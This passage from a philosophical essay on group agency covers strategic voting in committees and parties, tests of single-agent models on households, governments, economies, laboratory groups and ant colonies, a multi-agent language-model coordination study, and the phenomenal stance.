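Either lie alone would have been enough for the committee to refuse tenure. If only B lies, it refuses because of the research, and if only C lies, it refuses because of the teaching. So the second observer can predict the decision without knowing who will lie, but would need to know that to predict the reasons the committee will give.

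She could even have used the simplest member model, which counts opinions on tenure. Under the premise-based procedure, that model can predict the wrong result when people vote sincerely. But when everyone cares only about the outcome, the result always matches the majority's opinion on tenure.

Realists emphasise that two groups with the same opinions can reach different verdicts by using different procedures. Moen replies that in his tenure committee example, the procedure makes no difference once people vote strategically. If B and C care most about refusing tenure, the committee refuses it under both the premise-based and the conclusion-based procedure. If B cares most that the committee recognises the research, and C that it recognises the teaching, the committee grants tenure under both. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B and C vote for tenure even though they think it undeserved,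 because granting it commits the committee to the premise each cares about.

However, the procedure matters if B and C care about different kinds of thing. Suppose B cares only about recognising the research and C only about refusing tenure. Under the premise-based procedure, B has no reason to lie, C votes against the teaching, and the committee refuses tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B votes for tenure to secure recognition of the research, A also votes for it, and the committee grants it. The members' preferences alone don't explain these results, but a member model can include the procedure among the members' circumstances, so the example doesn't show that we need a group mind.

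Whoever sets the agenda may not need to lie to get the result they want. If B chairs the meeting and the others vote sincerely, B can get a refusal by calling a single vote on tenure. Moen concludes that we should see such outcomes as the agenda setter's work, not as the output of a group mind. This is convincing when a chair picks the questions case by case, but less so when nobody present chose them. Pettit's judges, for example, have to consider harm and duty of care because the law makes liability depend on both.

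### A party that denies what its members believe

In the tenure case, at least one member sincerely held each view that the committee adopted. In Moen's other main example, a political party adopts a view that none of its members hold. Its three members agree that the party should support cutting greenhouse gas emissions if three things are true: the emissions cause global warming, cutting them won't harm the economy, and cutting them won't intolerably restrict liberty. All three know that emissions cause warming. B doubts only the claim about the economy, and C doubts only the claim about liberty. If they voted sincerely, every premise would pass and the party would support cuts that two of its three members oppose. B and C therefore vote against all three premises, so the party officially denies that emissions cause warming.

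Dennett holds that a false belief needs a special explanation, but here the evidence was plain and everyone had seen it. Moen concludes that the party has malfunctioned as an agent, and that we can understand why only by looking at its members.

The example needs special assumptions. B could have blocked the policy by lying about liberty alone, so the lie about warming was unnecessary. Moen explains the extra lie by supposing that the members aren't sure how the others will vote and want to be safe. The members must also not mind that their party now looks foolish.

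A realist could also say that the party is lying. People deny things they believe when the truth is inconvenient, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Moen answers that we have good reason to think that B and C voted insincerely, but none to think that the party's judgement was insincere. Whether we have such a reason depends on what else the party does. If it denies global warming but moves its seaside headquarters inland because of rising water, an observer would predict its behaviour better by assuming that it believes in global warming and has a motive for hiding that belief.

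### How often members misreport

Moen cites a proof by Franz Dietrich and List that, when propositions are linked, essentially every reasonable procedure short of dictatorship sometimes lets a member change the result by voting insincerely. But members who can do this don't always have an incentive to. If they all care most about the reasons, none of them has an incentive to vote insincerely under the premise-based procedure, and if they all care most about the outcome, none has one under the conclusion-based procedure. Moen replies that this kind of sincerity doesn't help realists, because the members' preferences still determine the result.

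List and Pettit also suggest a culture in which people earn one another's esteem by voting sincerely. Moen concedes that if members simply preferred honesty, the group's procedure would control its views and we would have to treat it as an agent. But he thinks esteem could produce that preference only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval, and approved of honesty. He doubts that they would approve of honesty when most of them benefit from lying, as they do on the tenure committee.

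Disapproval can also come from outsiders, though, and a lie can hurt the liar later. If B puts on record that this candidate's publications are weak, colleagues may quote B's words when B's own student applies with a similar list. Lying about premises is therefore riskier in groups that stick to their past judgements, which are also the groups that an agent model fits best. It is less risky in a committee that meets once and then dissolves.

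Even when members lie, the decision often stays the same. With three members and two premises, lying to get a preferred outcome changes the decision only where sincere votes would have produced a discursive dilemma. If opinions are independent and evenly spread, that happens in about 9 percent of cases. In the rest, the two models predict the same decision, though not always the same reasons. So strategic voting may make an agent model only modestly worse at forecasting decisions. It is a much bigger problem for the claim that a group's views are irreducible, because List and Pettit base that claim on the cases in which lying changes the decision.

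### What an observer can know

To predict the vote on tenure from the members, an observer needs to know what they care about as well as what they think. Suppose she knows everyone's opinions, but thinks B and C each have an independent 50 percent chance of caring most about the outcome, and therefore of lying. The committee grants tenure only if neither lies, so she should think refusal is 75 percent likely. If she lowers each chance to 20 percent, she should think tenure is 64 percent likely, and her best guess matches the agent model's. If she gives B and C the same chance of lying, the two models' best guesses differ only when that chance is above about 29 percent.

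She may not know the members' opinions either, and finding them out adds to the work of stating a member model. Politicians' opinions are the easiest to find out, because they vote in public for years and make speeches about what they want. Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, advises political theorists to keep analysing legislatures, parties and constituent assemblies through their members, because treating these bodies as agents hides strategic voting and control of the agenda. That seems right for a parliament with recorded votes. But an outsider may have no usable member model of a company board that meets in private and announces only its decisions. In that case the agent model is useful to her, but its usefulness gives her little reason to think that the board really has a mind.

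### Parsimony and the parts of a person

*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) adds an argument from parsimony. Moen borrows Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit also accept this principle, and criticise other theories for finding group agents too easily. Moen starts with the members, whose minds nobody in this debate disputes. He thinks their beliefs, desires and circumstances explain everything about the group, so he attributes no mind to the group itself.

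If we can explain a person's behaviour by neurons, a parsimony rule like this might seem to remove the person's mind as well. List and Pettit argue that we can no more understand a group through its members than a person through neurons. Moen answers that neurons aren't strategic agents. If we explained a person entirely by neurons, we would stop talking about beliefs and desires, whereas we explain a committee by its members' beliefs and desires. This is a real difference, but the member model may still miss a pattern in the committee's decisions that would persist even if its members were replaced.

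Another reply is that people also have competing parts. Moen imagines Linda, who ignores the evidence for global warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does now. Her reasoning resembles the party's. To explain self-control, the economists Richard Thaler and H. M. Shefrin even modelled each person as an organisation with a farsighted planner and several shortsighted "doers". If strategic conflict inside a group disqualifies it as an agent, perhaps Linda's inner conflict disqualifies her too.

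Moen denies that there are any agents inside Linda. When someone closes her eyes to avoid seeing a second piece of cake, the strategy is hers, and we can make sense of it by attributing beliefs and desires to her as a whole. He points out that Thomas Schelling, who founded the study of such conflicts, saw nothing mysterious in them. But we can't make sense of B's lie about the candidate without attributing a strategy to B.

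This answer fits awkwardly with the standard Moen applies to groups. If predictive gain justifies calling something an agent, and the model with a planner and doers predicts people's saving better than a simpler model does, then the doers seem to qualify. Independent evidence of aims separates the cases better. We can interview B, read B's letters and watch how B votes on other committees, so we have evidence of B's aims that doesn't come from the tenure decision. We have no such evidence for a doer, because we can't observe it apart from the person whose behaviour it is supposed to explain.

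### Flanagan's objection

Moen accepts that groups may adopt views their members don't hold, but denies that this gives groups control over their views. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) finds a gap in an earlier step of List and Pettit's argument. The voting results show that the intentions people attribute to groups can't all be both rational and determined by a rule from the members' attitudes. List and Pettit assume that the intentions are all rational, and infer that some of them don't follow from any such rule. But we could equally keep the rule and conclude that some of the intentions aren't rational.

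Flanagan thinks we need a rule that links members' votes to the group's decisions, because without one we couldn't find out what the group intends. We can learn what a woman intends by asking her, without knowing anything about her brain, because she knows what she intends and can tell us. A prime minister's spokesman can likewise ask the prime minister, but a court's spokesman has only the judges to ask, so he must find out how they voted and apply the court's rule for turning votes into decisions. List and Pettit point out that judges who notice a contradiction can vote again on which view to give up. Flanagan counts this as just another rule, and adds that with three or more possible revisions, the majority's preferences may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

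He also appeals to how people talk about courts. We say that a court has decided when most of its judges vote for an outcome, even if their published reasons show that the majority's beliefs don't support that outcome. He cites a 1949 US Supreme Court case in which Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Flanagan concludes that a group's intentions need only meet a lower standard of rationality. We would still refuse to say that a court preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

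Flanagan therefore accepts that there are group agents, but holds that they reduce to their members' attitudes and a rule. This is still a problem for an observer who models the group as an agent, because if a court's decisions needn't fit its beliefs, the observer can't safely infer one from the other.

Flanagan's argument works less well for groups we interpret by what they do. If a cartel cuts its prices wherever a new competitor opens, investigators can infer that it wants to keep competitors out, without knowing how its members reached the agreement. Flanagan doubts that behaviour alone could reveal anything as specific as a decision to ban a drug. But even if he is right, his argument is mainly about how we discover a group's intentions, and a group might have intentions we can't discover. He claims only to have undermined the irreducibility of group agency, not to have refuted it.

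### Useful fictions and real agents

Moen thinks group agency can be a useful fiction, and he doesn't want people to stop saying that companies want things. He borrows a list of such fictions from Pettit. An expressive fiction is a figure of speech that saves us from describing all the members. A pragmatic fiction gives standing to collective decisions, as in Thomas Hobbes's view that a group speaks through an authorised representative and that the majority's voice counts as everyone's. A theoretical fiction is a modelling device, as when scholars of international relations suppose that one country's defence spending depends on its beliefs about another's.

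Pettit drew up the list to reject it. He objects that Hobbes's majority can contradict itself, and that if treating a group as an agent works, its agency is not fictional. Moen accepts that contradictions can arise but says that individuals still control how the group resolves them. He also warns that the fiction fails when members give their group false information. He thinks we can use an agent model when it is convenient, but should look at the members when they have reason to lie.

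Much of this dispute is empirical. Researchers could compare members' private opinions with their votes to see how often they lie, test whether norms of honesty reduce lying, and measure how well each kind of model predicts new decisions. But Moen and Pettit could agree on all the results and still disagree about whether a committee is really an agent, because that also depends on whether an agent model must outperform every member model or only capture a real pattern.

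Other standards of reality depend less on prediction. For example, the acquiescence that Pettit requires of members must be intentional but need not always be voluntary, according to *Five elements of group agency* (2025). B and C could lie about the candidate and still acquiesce in this sense, as long as they went along with whatever the committee announced. The committee could then keep its commitments even if the reasons it gave for them were false.

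In *Two theories of group agency*, Strohmaier (2019) defends functionalism, the view that a group's agency depends on its internal workings, against the interpretationism of Tollefsen, List and Pettit. He uses cases in which two distinct groups always have the same members, who know what each group has decided. For example, the same seven people might serve as both a village's flood committee and its library board. If functionalism is right, strategic voting counts against a group's agency only when it disrupts the internal workings that made the group an agent.

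Roth's *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own* (2014) separates two reasons for thinking that we can't do without group minds. One is explanatory, and requires a social theory that does better than its individualist rivals. Moen argues against this one. The other is practical, because people who want their group to achieve something have to keep its judgements and plans consistent, whether or not an outside theorist needs to posit a group mind. Even B's lie depends on members keeping the committee consistent. B misreports the candidate's research only because B expects the committee to draw its conclusion from its premises. If nobody held the committee to that, B could praise the research and vote against tenure.

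## How well single-agent models predict households, states, committees and colonies

The tenure committee is imaginary, so it shows only that an agent model could fail. To learn when agent models do fail, researchers need to study real collectives for which an agent model and an alternative model predict different behavior. They have seldom scored both models on the same decisions, as an observer could with the river committee. More often they test one implication of the agent model.

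### Who gets the child benefit

Economists traditionally treated a married couple as one consumer. In this unitary model, as Pollak describes it, the couple maximises a single family utility function within a family budget. Only their total income affects what they buy, so a couple with £200 a week should buy the same things whether the husband or the wife brings in £150 of it. Economists call this income pooling.

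Wages are a poor test of pooling. A wife who earns more may also work longer hours and need more childcare and work clothes, so the couple's spending would change even if they had only one set of goals. A better test is to move money from one spouse to the other while changing nothing else.

In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) studied a change in how the United Kingdom supported parents. Until the late 1970s, the state helped them partly through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. It then replaced the allowance with child benefit, which went to the mother. After the change, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. If couples pooled their income, this shift should not have happened.

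Spending on women's clothes might have risen without the change, so later researchers looked at married couples without children, whom it didn't affect, and found no similar shift. A couple acting as a single agent might spend more on children's clothes because it thinks money called "child benefit" should go on children, but that wouldn't explain the rise in spending on women's clothes.

The result doesn't measure how badly the unitary model predicts a family's total spending. Pollak points out that income from sources other than work has received more attention in this debate than its small share of family budgets justifies. A couple could fail the pooling test over a few pounds a week and still spend on rent and groceries much as a single agent would.

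The economists Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori ran a different test in 1998, on Canadian surveys of household spending. Suppose bread goes up by a penny, someone gives a shopper just enough money to make up for it, and she then buys two more pints of milk a year. If she is consistent, she would have bought two more loaves of bread a year had milk gone up by a penny instead, with the same kind of compensation. Single people's spending was consistent with this rule but couples' spending was not, which makes it less likely that the unitary model fails for couples merely because people in general are inconsistent shoppers.

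Browning and Chiappori couldn't reject a looser model, in which husband and wife want different things but reach an efficient bargain, meaning that no other way of spending the money would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. We can write this as a couple that maximises

μ × (his utility) + (1 − μ) × (her utility)

where μ is his bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Suppose they have £100 for clothes, each cares only about their own, and each person's utility is the logarithm of what they get. The best split then gives him £100 × μ. If moving the child benefit to her lowers μ from 0.6 to 0.5, his share falls from £60 to £50.

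If μ never changed, the couple would behave as one agent with the weighted sum as its goal. But μ seems to depend on who receives the money, which conflicts with the unitary model. An observer could still call the couple an agent, though she would have to add that its goals change when the government changes which partner it pays.

Economists who studied a French household survey also rejected the unitary model but not the looser model, in which households bargain efficiently. Even the looser model doesn't always hold. In rural Burkina Faso, households farmed women's plots less intensively than similar plots held by men. An efficient bargain would probably have spread labour and fertiliser more evenly and produced more food in total.

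### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The political scientist Graham Allison explained the decision in three ways in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). He argued that most analysts of foreign policy rely on one model without noticing it, treating a government as a single person who chooses the best means to its ends.

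Allison calls this the rational policy model, or Model I. He illustrates it with Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush's explanation of why the Soviet Union sent the missiles. They argued that a much smaller number of medium-range missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba, but the Soviet Union also sent intermediate-range missiles, which were more expensive and easier to see. They concluded that the Soviet leaders wanted to overcome America's lead in nuclear weapons. The Model I explanation of the blockade is that Washington chose it because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike.

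Model II treats government action as the output of large organisations following routines. On Allison's account, ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, partly because the air force and the CIA disputed which should fly the plane. A model of the government as a single agent that badly wanted to know what was there would have predicted an earlier flight.

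Model III treats the decision as the result of bargaining among officials. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted an air strike, while others, including his brother Robert and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to favour a blockade. A Model III analyst explains the result by asking what each official wanted and which of them the president listened to.

Allison compares the analyst to someone watching a chess game on a screen who can see the moves but not who makes them. This observer would naturally assume one player on each side, as the computer's opponent did in Dennett's example, but some patterns of moves should make her doubt it. If the same few pieces attacked again and again according to a fixed plan, separate organisations might be moving them by routine. If a black rook's move lost Black a knight and gained nothing except a more important position for the rook, she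 might suspect that several players with their own aims were choosing Black's moves.

Allison's paper is a weak test of the three models. He says his accounts of the blockade are mainly exercises in producing hypotheses, and each explains a decision that was already known rather than forecasting one. He also warns that an imaginative analyst can find a goal to fit any government action. McGregor and colleagues later proved that the same problem arises in a formal setting.

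His choice of case does give the argument some force. Model I should work best when a few men are deciding under an extreme threat, so if the other models add something there, they should add more to the study of farm subsidies. But the argument depends on whether they do. *Rethinking Allison Models* credits Allison with making explicit what earlier studies of bureaucracy had left readers to infer. It also objects that his Model I is cruder than good rational-actor theories, which allow for uncertainty and opponents who plan ahead, and that Model III includes so much that it is hard to say what it rules out. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis, revised with Philip Zelikow, fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of these conceptual problems unresolved.

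Model I can also be applied without knowing how a government works internally, an advantage that is hard to see in a single case study. Thomas Schelling used it to argue that nuclear deterrence is stable when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back, because a rational state wouldn't strike first in that situation. He could make this argument even though outsiders knew little about Soviet ministries. But it leaves out a war that starts because someone follows a routine at the wrong moment, which is the kind of danger Model II would lead an analyst to look for.

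### The consumer who stands for everyone

Unlike a government, which has someone who can order a blockade, an economy has nobody who decides how much its households will spend. Yet many economic models replace millions of households with one "representative" household whose choices equal their total. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argues that this device "deserves a decent burial".

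In an invented example of the basic difficulty, Ann spends all her money on bread and Bob spends all of his on wine. Both goods cost £1 a unit, and Ann and Bob have £100 between them. When Ann has £70, they buy 70 units of bread and 30 of wine. When Bob has £70, they buy 30 of bread and 70 of wine. They could have afforded either bundle both times, so an observer who saw only the totals and modelled them as one agent would think that agent's preferences had changed, even though neither Ann's nor Bob's had.

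A series of theorems generalizes this point. Suppose every consumer is rational in the textbook sense, and consider how the total amount people want to buy, less what they already own, varies with prices. Kirman explains that only three properties carry over from individuals to this total: it changes smoothly with prices, it is consistent with the budget of the economy as a whole, and it depends only on relative prices. Any pattern with these properties, however erratic, could come from some population of rational people. Kirman and Koch proved that this remains true even if everyone has identical tastes and almost the same income. The theorems don't show how often real economies behave erratically, but they do mean that nobody can justify a representative household simply by pointing out that its members are rational and much alike. Jackson and Yariv reach a similar conclusion with a different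 argument in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, showing that a representative can inherit the structure of people's preferences only if those preferences take a very restricted mathematical form.

A representative agent that has fitted past data perfectly may stop fitting when a policy changes. Kirman's example is a proposal to steady share prices by limiting how much investors can borrow to buy shares, which would affect only some investors. Economists could then construct a new representative whose choices match the new totals, but it would differ from the old one, and a forecast from the old one would have been wrong. By the standard of *Discovering Agents*, the old representative fails because it stops predicting the totals when someone intervenes.

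Even if it passes, matching the total both before and after the change, we can't conclude that people are better off when the representative is. In 1984, Michael Jerison constructed a numerical example with two consumers who always receive fixed shares of total income. Their representative prefers the first of two situations, while both consumers prefer the second. So an agent model can predict a collective's choices without error and still be wrong about what is good for every one of its members. Anyone who wants to use an agent model for something other than prediction, such as deciding which policy would be better for a country, has to look at how the members themselves would fare.

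A further problem with testing is that when a single-agent model fails, it is unclear whether the theory of spending is wrong or only the assumption that there is one spender. For example, economists have long puzzled over why total spending in the United States reacts less to changes in income than theory predicts. One proposed explanation is that the representative consumer looks very far ahead. Kirman prefers Richard Clarida's explanation. In Clarida's model, ordinary people of different ages each save for retirement, and their combined spending is smooth, as it is in the data.

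An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built an artificial economy of many different households that couldn't fully insure themselves or freely adjust their working hours. They then tried to explain the economy's total employment, consumption and wages as the choices of a single household. That household needed strange preferences, which either kept changing or broke a standard assumption about how people value more of something. Economists often get similar preferences when they fit a single household to real American data. In the artificial economy, we know the mixture of households causes the strange preferences because the researchers built it in, but this doesn't prove that it causes them in the real data.

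Differences between people can also make their total demand more orderly than any one person's. Kirman describes Werner Hildenbrand's result that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below it, total demand for each good falls as its price rises, even if some individuals' demand does not. Jumps in individual spending happen at different prices and so cancel out. Agent models in general therefore call for caution, because a collective's orderly behaviour may come from averaging, with nothing in the collective pursuing a goal.

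### Groups in the laboratory

In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) review experiments that give the same problem to individuals and to small groups. They conclude that the groups usually come closer to the rational agent of economic theory.

Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) describes several of the games. In one, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average. Someone who expects the others to pick at random should pick 25, someone who expects the others to pick 25 should pick 12, and if everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all pick 0. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals.

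In the Linda problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. She is at least as likely to be a bank teller, because that includes bank tellers who are active feminists. Early research found that 85 percent of individuals got this wrong. Pairs and groups of three do better.

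In the trust game, one player sends some money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. Groups send and return less than individuals do. This is closer to what theory predicts for selfish players, but it leaves both sides poorer than if they had trusted each other.

A model of the individual members can also predict that groups do better than individuals on the Linda problem. If 85 percent of individuals get it wrong, and a group gets it right whenever at least one member does, then about 72 percent of pairs and 61 percent of trios should get it wrong. Groups would improve simply because the member who sees the answer can explain it to the rest. A lower number in the guessing game isn't always a sign of better reasoning either. If the others average 40, the best choice is 20, and a group that chooses 0 has misjudged them.

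The evidence is also less uniform than the title of Charness and Sutter's review (see *Suggested further reading*) suggests. In experiments they list where one side proposed how to split a sum and the other could only accept or reject, groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals did. When the other side had no say, one experiment found no significant difference in how much groups and individuals gave away, and another found that groups gave almost 40 percent less. Two studies of choices between gambles found no systematic difference in how often groups and individuals broke the axioms of rational choice. Groups were more cautious than individuals in some experiments on risk and less cautious in others. In a game about wages and effort, groups offered lower wages than individuals when their members talked by electronic chat, but not when they met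 face to face.

Charness and Sutter warn that we can't assume people will decide as a group what they would decide alone. This is a problem only for the simplest member model, which makes exactly that assumption. In the experiment that found no difference in giving, for example, the more generous member of a pair had more influence on the joint decision, and an observer could use that fact to predict the decision. Sutter also found that investment decisions one person made on behalf of a group didn't differ significantly from those that groups made together. Some of the difference between groups and individuals may therefore come from being responsible for other people's money.

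### Colonies and single ants

Biologists can test whether an ant colony chooses consistently. *Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities and have to find a new home when the old one breaks. Suppose a colony can choose between nest A, which is dark with a wide entrance, and nest B, which is brighter with a narrow one. The ants like darkness and narrow entrances, so neither nest is better in every way. A third nest, the decoy, is as bright as B but has a slightly wider entrance, which makes it clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A. A consistent chooser who preferred A to B should still do so when the decoy is added, but people and many animals shift towards B, apparently because it looks good next to the decoy.

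Biologists first offered whole ant colonies a choice of nests that included a decoy, and the colonies' preferences didn't shift. Sasaki and Pratt then compared colonies with lone ants in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011). The decoy changed the lone ants' preferences but not the colonies'. Assuming stable preferences therefore predicts a colony's choice of nest better than an individual ant's.

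The likely reason is that most ants in a colony visit only one of the sites, so they have nothing to compare it with. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, modelled scouts that accept a nest if it is good enough for them and otherwise keep looking. A scout that accepts a nest recruits others to it. Suppose each recruiter brings in, on average, 0.8 new recruiters per round at a good nest and 0.4 at a poor one. If each nest starts with one recruiter, after five rounds the good nest will have about 19 and the poor one about 5. A third nest doesn't change that ratio as long as there are enough ants left to recruit. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a threshold model like this reproduces the collective choices biologists have observed.

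So a member model with very simple members also predicts what the colony does, including where it should go wrong. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (2013), Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues varied how much two nests differed in quality. Colonies picked the better nest more often than lone ants when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. Recruitment magnifies a slight advantage that one ant could easily miss, but it can also magnify an early mistake that one ant would have corrected. Thinking of the colony as a cleverer ant gives no reason to expect it to do worse when the choice is easy.

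She would also be wrong about timing. Lone ants take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they are different, as if comparing them, while colonies move faster when the nests are similar. *Temnothorax* colonies aren't always consistent either. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes them as immune to irrationality only "in some situations", and notes that slime moulds change their preferences when more food is on offer. In its model, recruitment itself causes such changes. The best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so a group whose feedback is right for two options may choose differently among three.

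### Ten language models and a hidden number

Changing how a group's members think is easier with language models than with ants, because a researcher can rewrite the models' instructions. Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses this to study when a group of models is an integrated collective and when it is a mere collection. Ten copies of a model such as GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers should add up to a hidden target. The agents aren't told the size of the group or what the others proposed, only whether each round's total was too high or too low.

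The game is harder for identical agents than it sounds. Suppose the target is 100 and ten agents' proposals add up to 104. If all ten lower their numbers by 1, the total falls to 94. If they all then raise them by 1, it returns to 104, and this cycle can repeat forever. They need four agents to lower their numbers by 1 while the other six keep theirs, but nobody assigns those roles.

Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several agents carry together but none carries alone. If two people each toss a coin and win when the coins match, we need to see both coins to know whether they won, because seeing only one leaves the odds even. Riedl measured whether the agents' past proposals, taken together, predicted what the group did next in a way that their separate proposals couldn't. Groups with no special instructions showed some synergy over time but little coordination between agents.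 When each agent had its own persona, the agents took on stable, different roles. When Riedl also instructed them to think about what the other agents might do, these roles began to complement one another in pursuit of the target.

A 2026 follow-up, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, notes that researchers often explain the success of a group of models by calling it more than the sum of its parts, and recommends a test like Riedl's before making that claim. A group of ten can beat one model merely by having ten tries. In Riedl's task, performance improved only when the agents were both aligned on the target and different enough to complement one another. The follow-up reports the same pattern in human groups, and suggests that the instruction to think about others moved the models from a chaotic regime into a stable one.

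These tests compare a group with its members taken separately, which is less demanding than comparing it with a model of the members that includes their interactions. Synergy also doesn't require a goal. Rush-hour traffic has a lot of synergy, since whether a junction jams depends on which cars arrive together, but traffic has no goal. Riedl's groups did have a target, but only because he gave them one.

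### What the successes have in common

Conflict over who gets what was the main reason single-agent models failed. Couples failed the pooling test because the spouses wanted different things, and the representative household fails when policies move money between people who would spend it differently. The laboratory groups mostly avoided this problem because experimenters usually pay every member of a group the same. So did the ants, because a worker that sends her colony to a bad nest has to live there too. The models' success with laboratory groups and ants is therefore weak evidence that they would predict the behavior of a cabinet in which every minister wants a larger budget.

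People with different goals can still act as one agent if they have a procedure for making decisions that bind them all. The Canadian couples seem to have bargained efficiently, and an observer could have treated each couple as an agent as long as neither spouse gained power over the other. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about Cuba, but he could make the decision, and the navy then had to carry it out. This may be why Model I explains the blockade better than it explains the delay in sending the spy plane, since two agencies could hold up the flight while they argued. An economy has no binding procedure, but an ant colony does. Once enough ants have gathered in one nest, they start carrying the rest of the colony there.

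Feedback lets a colony choose better than its members on hard problems, but it can also lock the colony into a mistake. Nor is it enough for good coordination, even when every member has the same goal. In the plain groups of language models, every model had the same goal and received "too high" and "too low" feedback, but the groups coordinated poorly until Riedl changed their instructions.

Natural selection gives a reason to expect an agent model of a colony to predict well, even before anyone has tested it. Colonies that chose bad nests left fewer descendants, so over many generations the rules that individual ants follow came to serve the colony. No comparable process has removed couples who spend their child benefit inefficiently. But selection only favours good choices in situations that colonies have often met, so the model may fail when a laboratory offers ants an unusual set of nests.

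These conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. An ant colony has a shared goal, a binding procedure, feedback and a long history of selection, while an economy lacks most of these. To separate their effects, researchers could repeat the games that Charness and Sutter review but pay the members of each group unequally, so that one gains from a risky choice and another from a safe one. Some groups would decide by a binding vote, and others would argue until someone gave in. The researchers could then compare how well a single set of preferences predicts the choices of each kind of group.

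## What attributing experience adds to attributing beliefs and goals

The models that succeeded with laboratory groups and ant colonies didn't include feelings. A biologist can predict which nest a colony will choose without supposing that the colony feels anything about losing its old one. Starting with an animal that most people think has feelings makes it easier to see whether attributing them could add anything.

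Suppose a dog has a thorn in its paw. If we say only that it wants to avoid damage, we can predict that it will keep weight off the paw. If we say that it is in pain, we can also predict that it will eat less, sleep badly and snap at a child, none of which protects the paw. These extra predictions all come from what pain does to the dog's appetite, sleep and patience. A robot dog with an internal setting that had the same effects would behave the same way whether or not it felt anything. If experience is distinct from any function, as Block thinks, then once we know how a state functions, adding that it is felt doesn't change our predictions.

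Suppose a flood kills several people, and afterwards the river committee opens the gate at water levels it used to ignore, although another flood is no more likely than before. An agent model with only the old beliefs and goal might give each of these votes a probability of 10 percent, so each vote takes 3.32 bits to encode. Adding "a flood makes the committee afraid" to the model might take 12 bits. If the new model gives each vote a probability of 90 percent, each vote takes only 0.15 bits, and by the fourth vote the addition has saved more bits than it took. But "a flood lowers the committee's threshold" would predict these votes just as well. "Afraid" is the better word only if the committee also shows other effects of fear, for example if it stops listening to critics and then slowly calms down. Even then, the predictions rely on fear's effects rather than on what it feels like.

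Imagining how something feels can still be a useful shortcut for predicting what it will do. We can predict how a dog with a thorn in its paw will behave by imagining a thorn in our own foot and noticing what we would want to do, without any theory of pain. This works because dogs are built much like us. It is riskier with a committee, which may lack the responses we imagine. For example, a committee can't lose its appetite, even if its members can.

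### The phenomenal stance

In 2006, Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack proposed that attributing experience mainly guides moral concern. They called this attribution the phenomenal stance, to distinguish it from Dennett's intentional stance. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, illustrate the difference with a chess computer. We attribute goals to the computer in order to play against it, but we wouldn't mind turning it into a toaster if it bored us. They also quote Dennett's remark that when we declare a man insane, we stop holding him accountable but still treat him as a person in most other ways. On Robbins and Jack's account, we care how we treat him because we think he can suffer, and we don't need a further reason to care about suffering.

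Robbins and Jack supported the distinction with evidence about two kinds of empathy. Psychopaths do well on tests of inferring what other people think, and can even identify emotions from photographs of eyes, but their bodies react less than other people's to pictures of distress. Autistic people are supposed to show the opposite pattern, with trouble inferring thoughts but a normal bodily reaction to distress. Theriault and Young warn that the claim about autistic people is controversial, because some have difficulty recognising basic emotions in faces and individuals vary widely. The evidence about psychopaths is also limited, because someone who looks at a pair of eyes and answers "frightened" has attributed a feeling. Psychopaths may therefore be able to attribute feelings to other people but lack concern about them.

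In a more direct survey, published in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the mental capacities of babies, robots, dead people, adults, God and others. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the answers. The first, which they called experience, included hunger, fear, pain and joy, and accounted for 88 percent. The second, agency, included self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for another 8 percent. People were more reluctant to harm whatever they rated high on experience, and more willing to punish whatever they rated high on agency.

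Jack and Robbins returned to the subject in 2012 with four studies. In two, they varied the description of a creature's mind and found that people's concern for it depended mostly on whether it could have experiences. In the other two, they varied how much concern people had for something and found that greater concern led people to attribute more of a mind to it, especially more capacity for experience. If caring about a collective such as a nation likewise makes people more inclined to think it suffers, their belief is poor evidence that it does.

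Friedman and Jack link the phenomenal stance to brain activity. They hypothesize that when people are emotionally engaged with others, the brain's default mode network is more active than usual and its task-positive network is less active. Even if they are right, scanning an observer's brain would show which stance she was taking, but not whether the thing she was thinking about could feel.

### Wyrwa's criticism

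Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, accepts that the mental states we attribute to others affect how much we care about them, but denies that this has much to do with phenomenal consciousness. One of Wyrwa's objections is that the stance requires ordinary people to recognise experience as such, when experiments suggest they have no concept of it.

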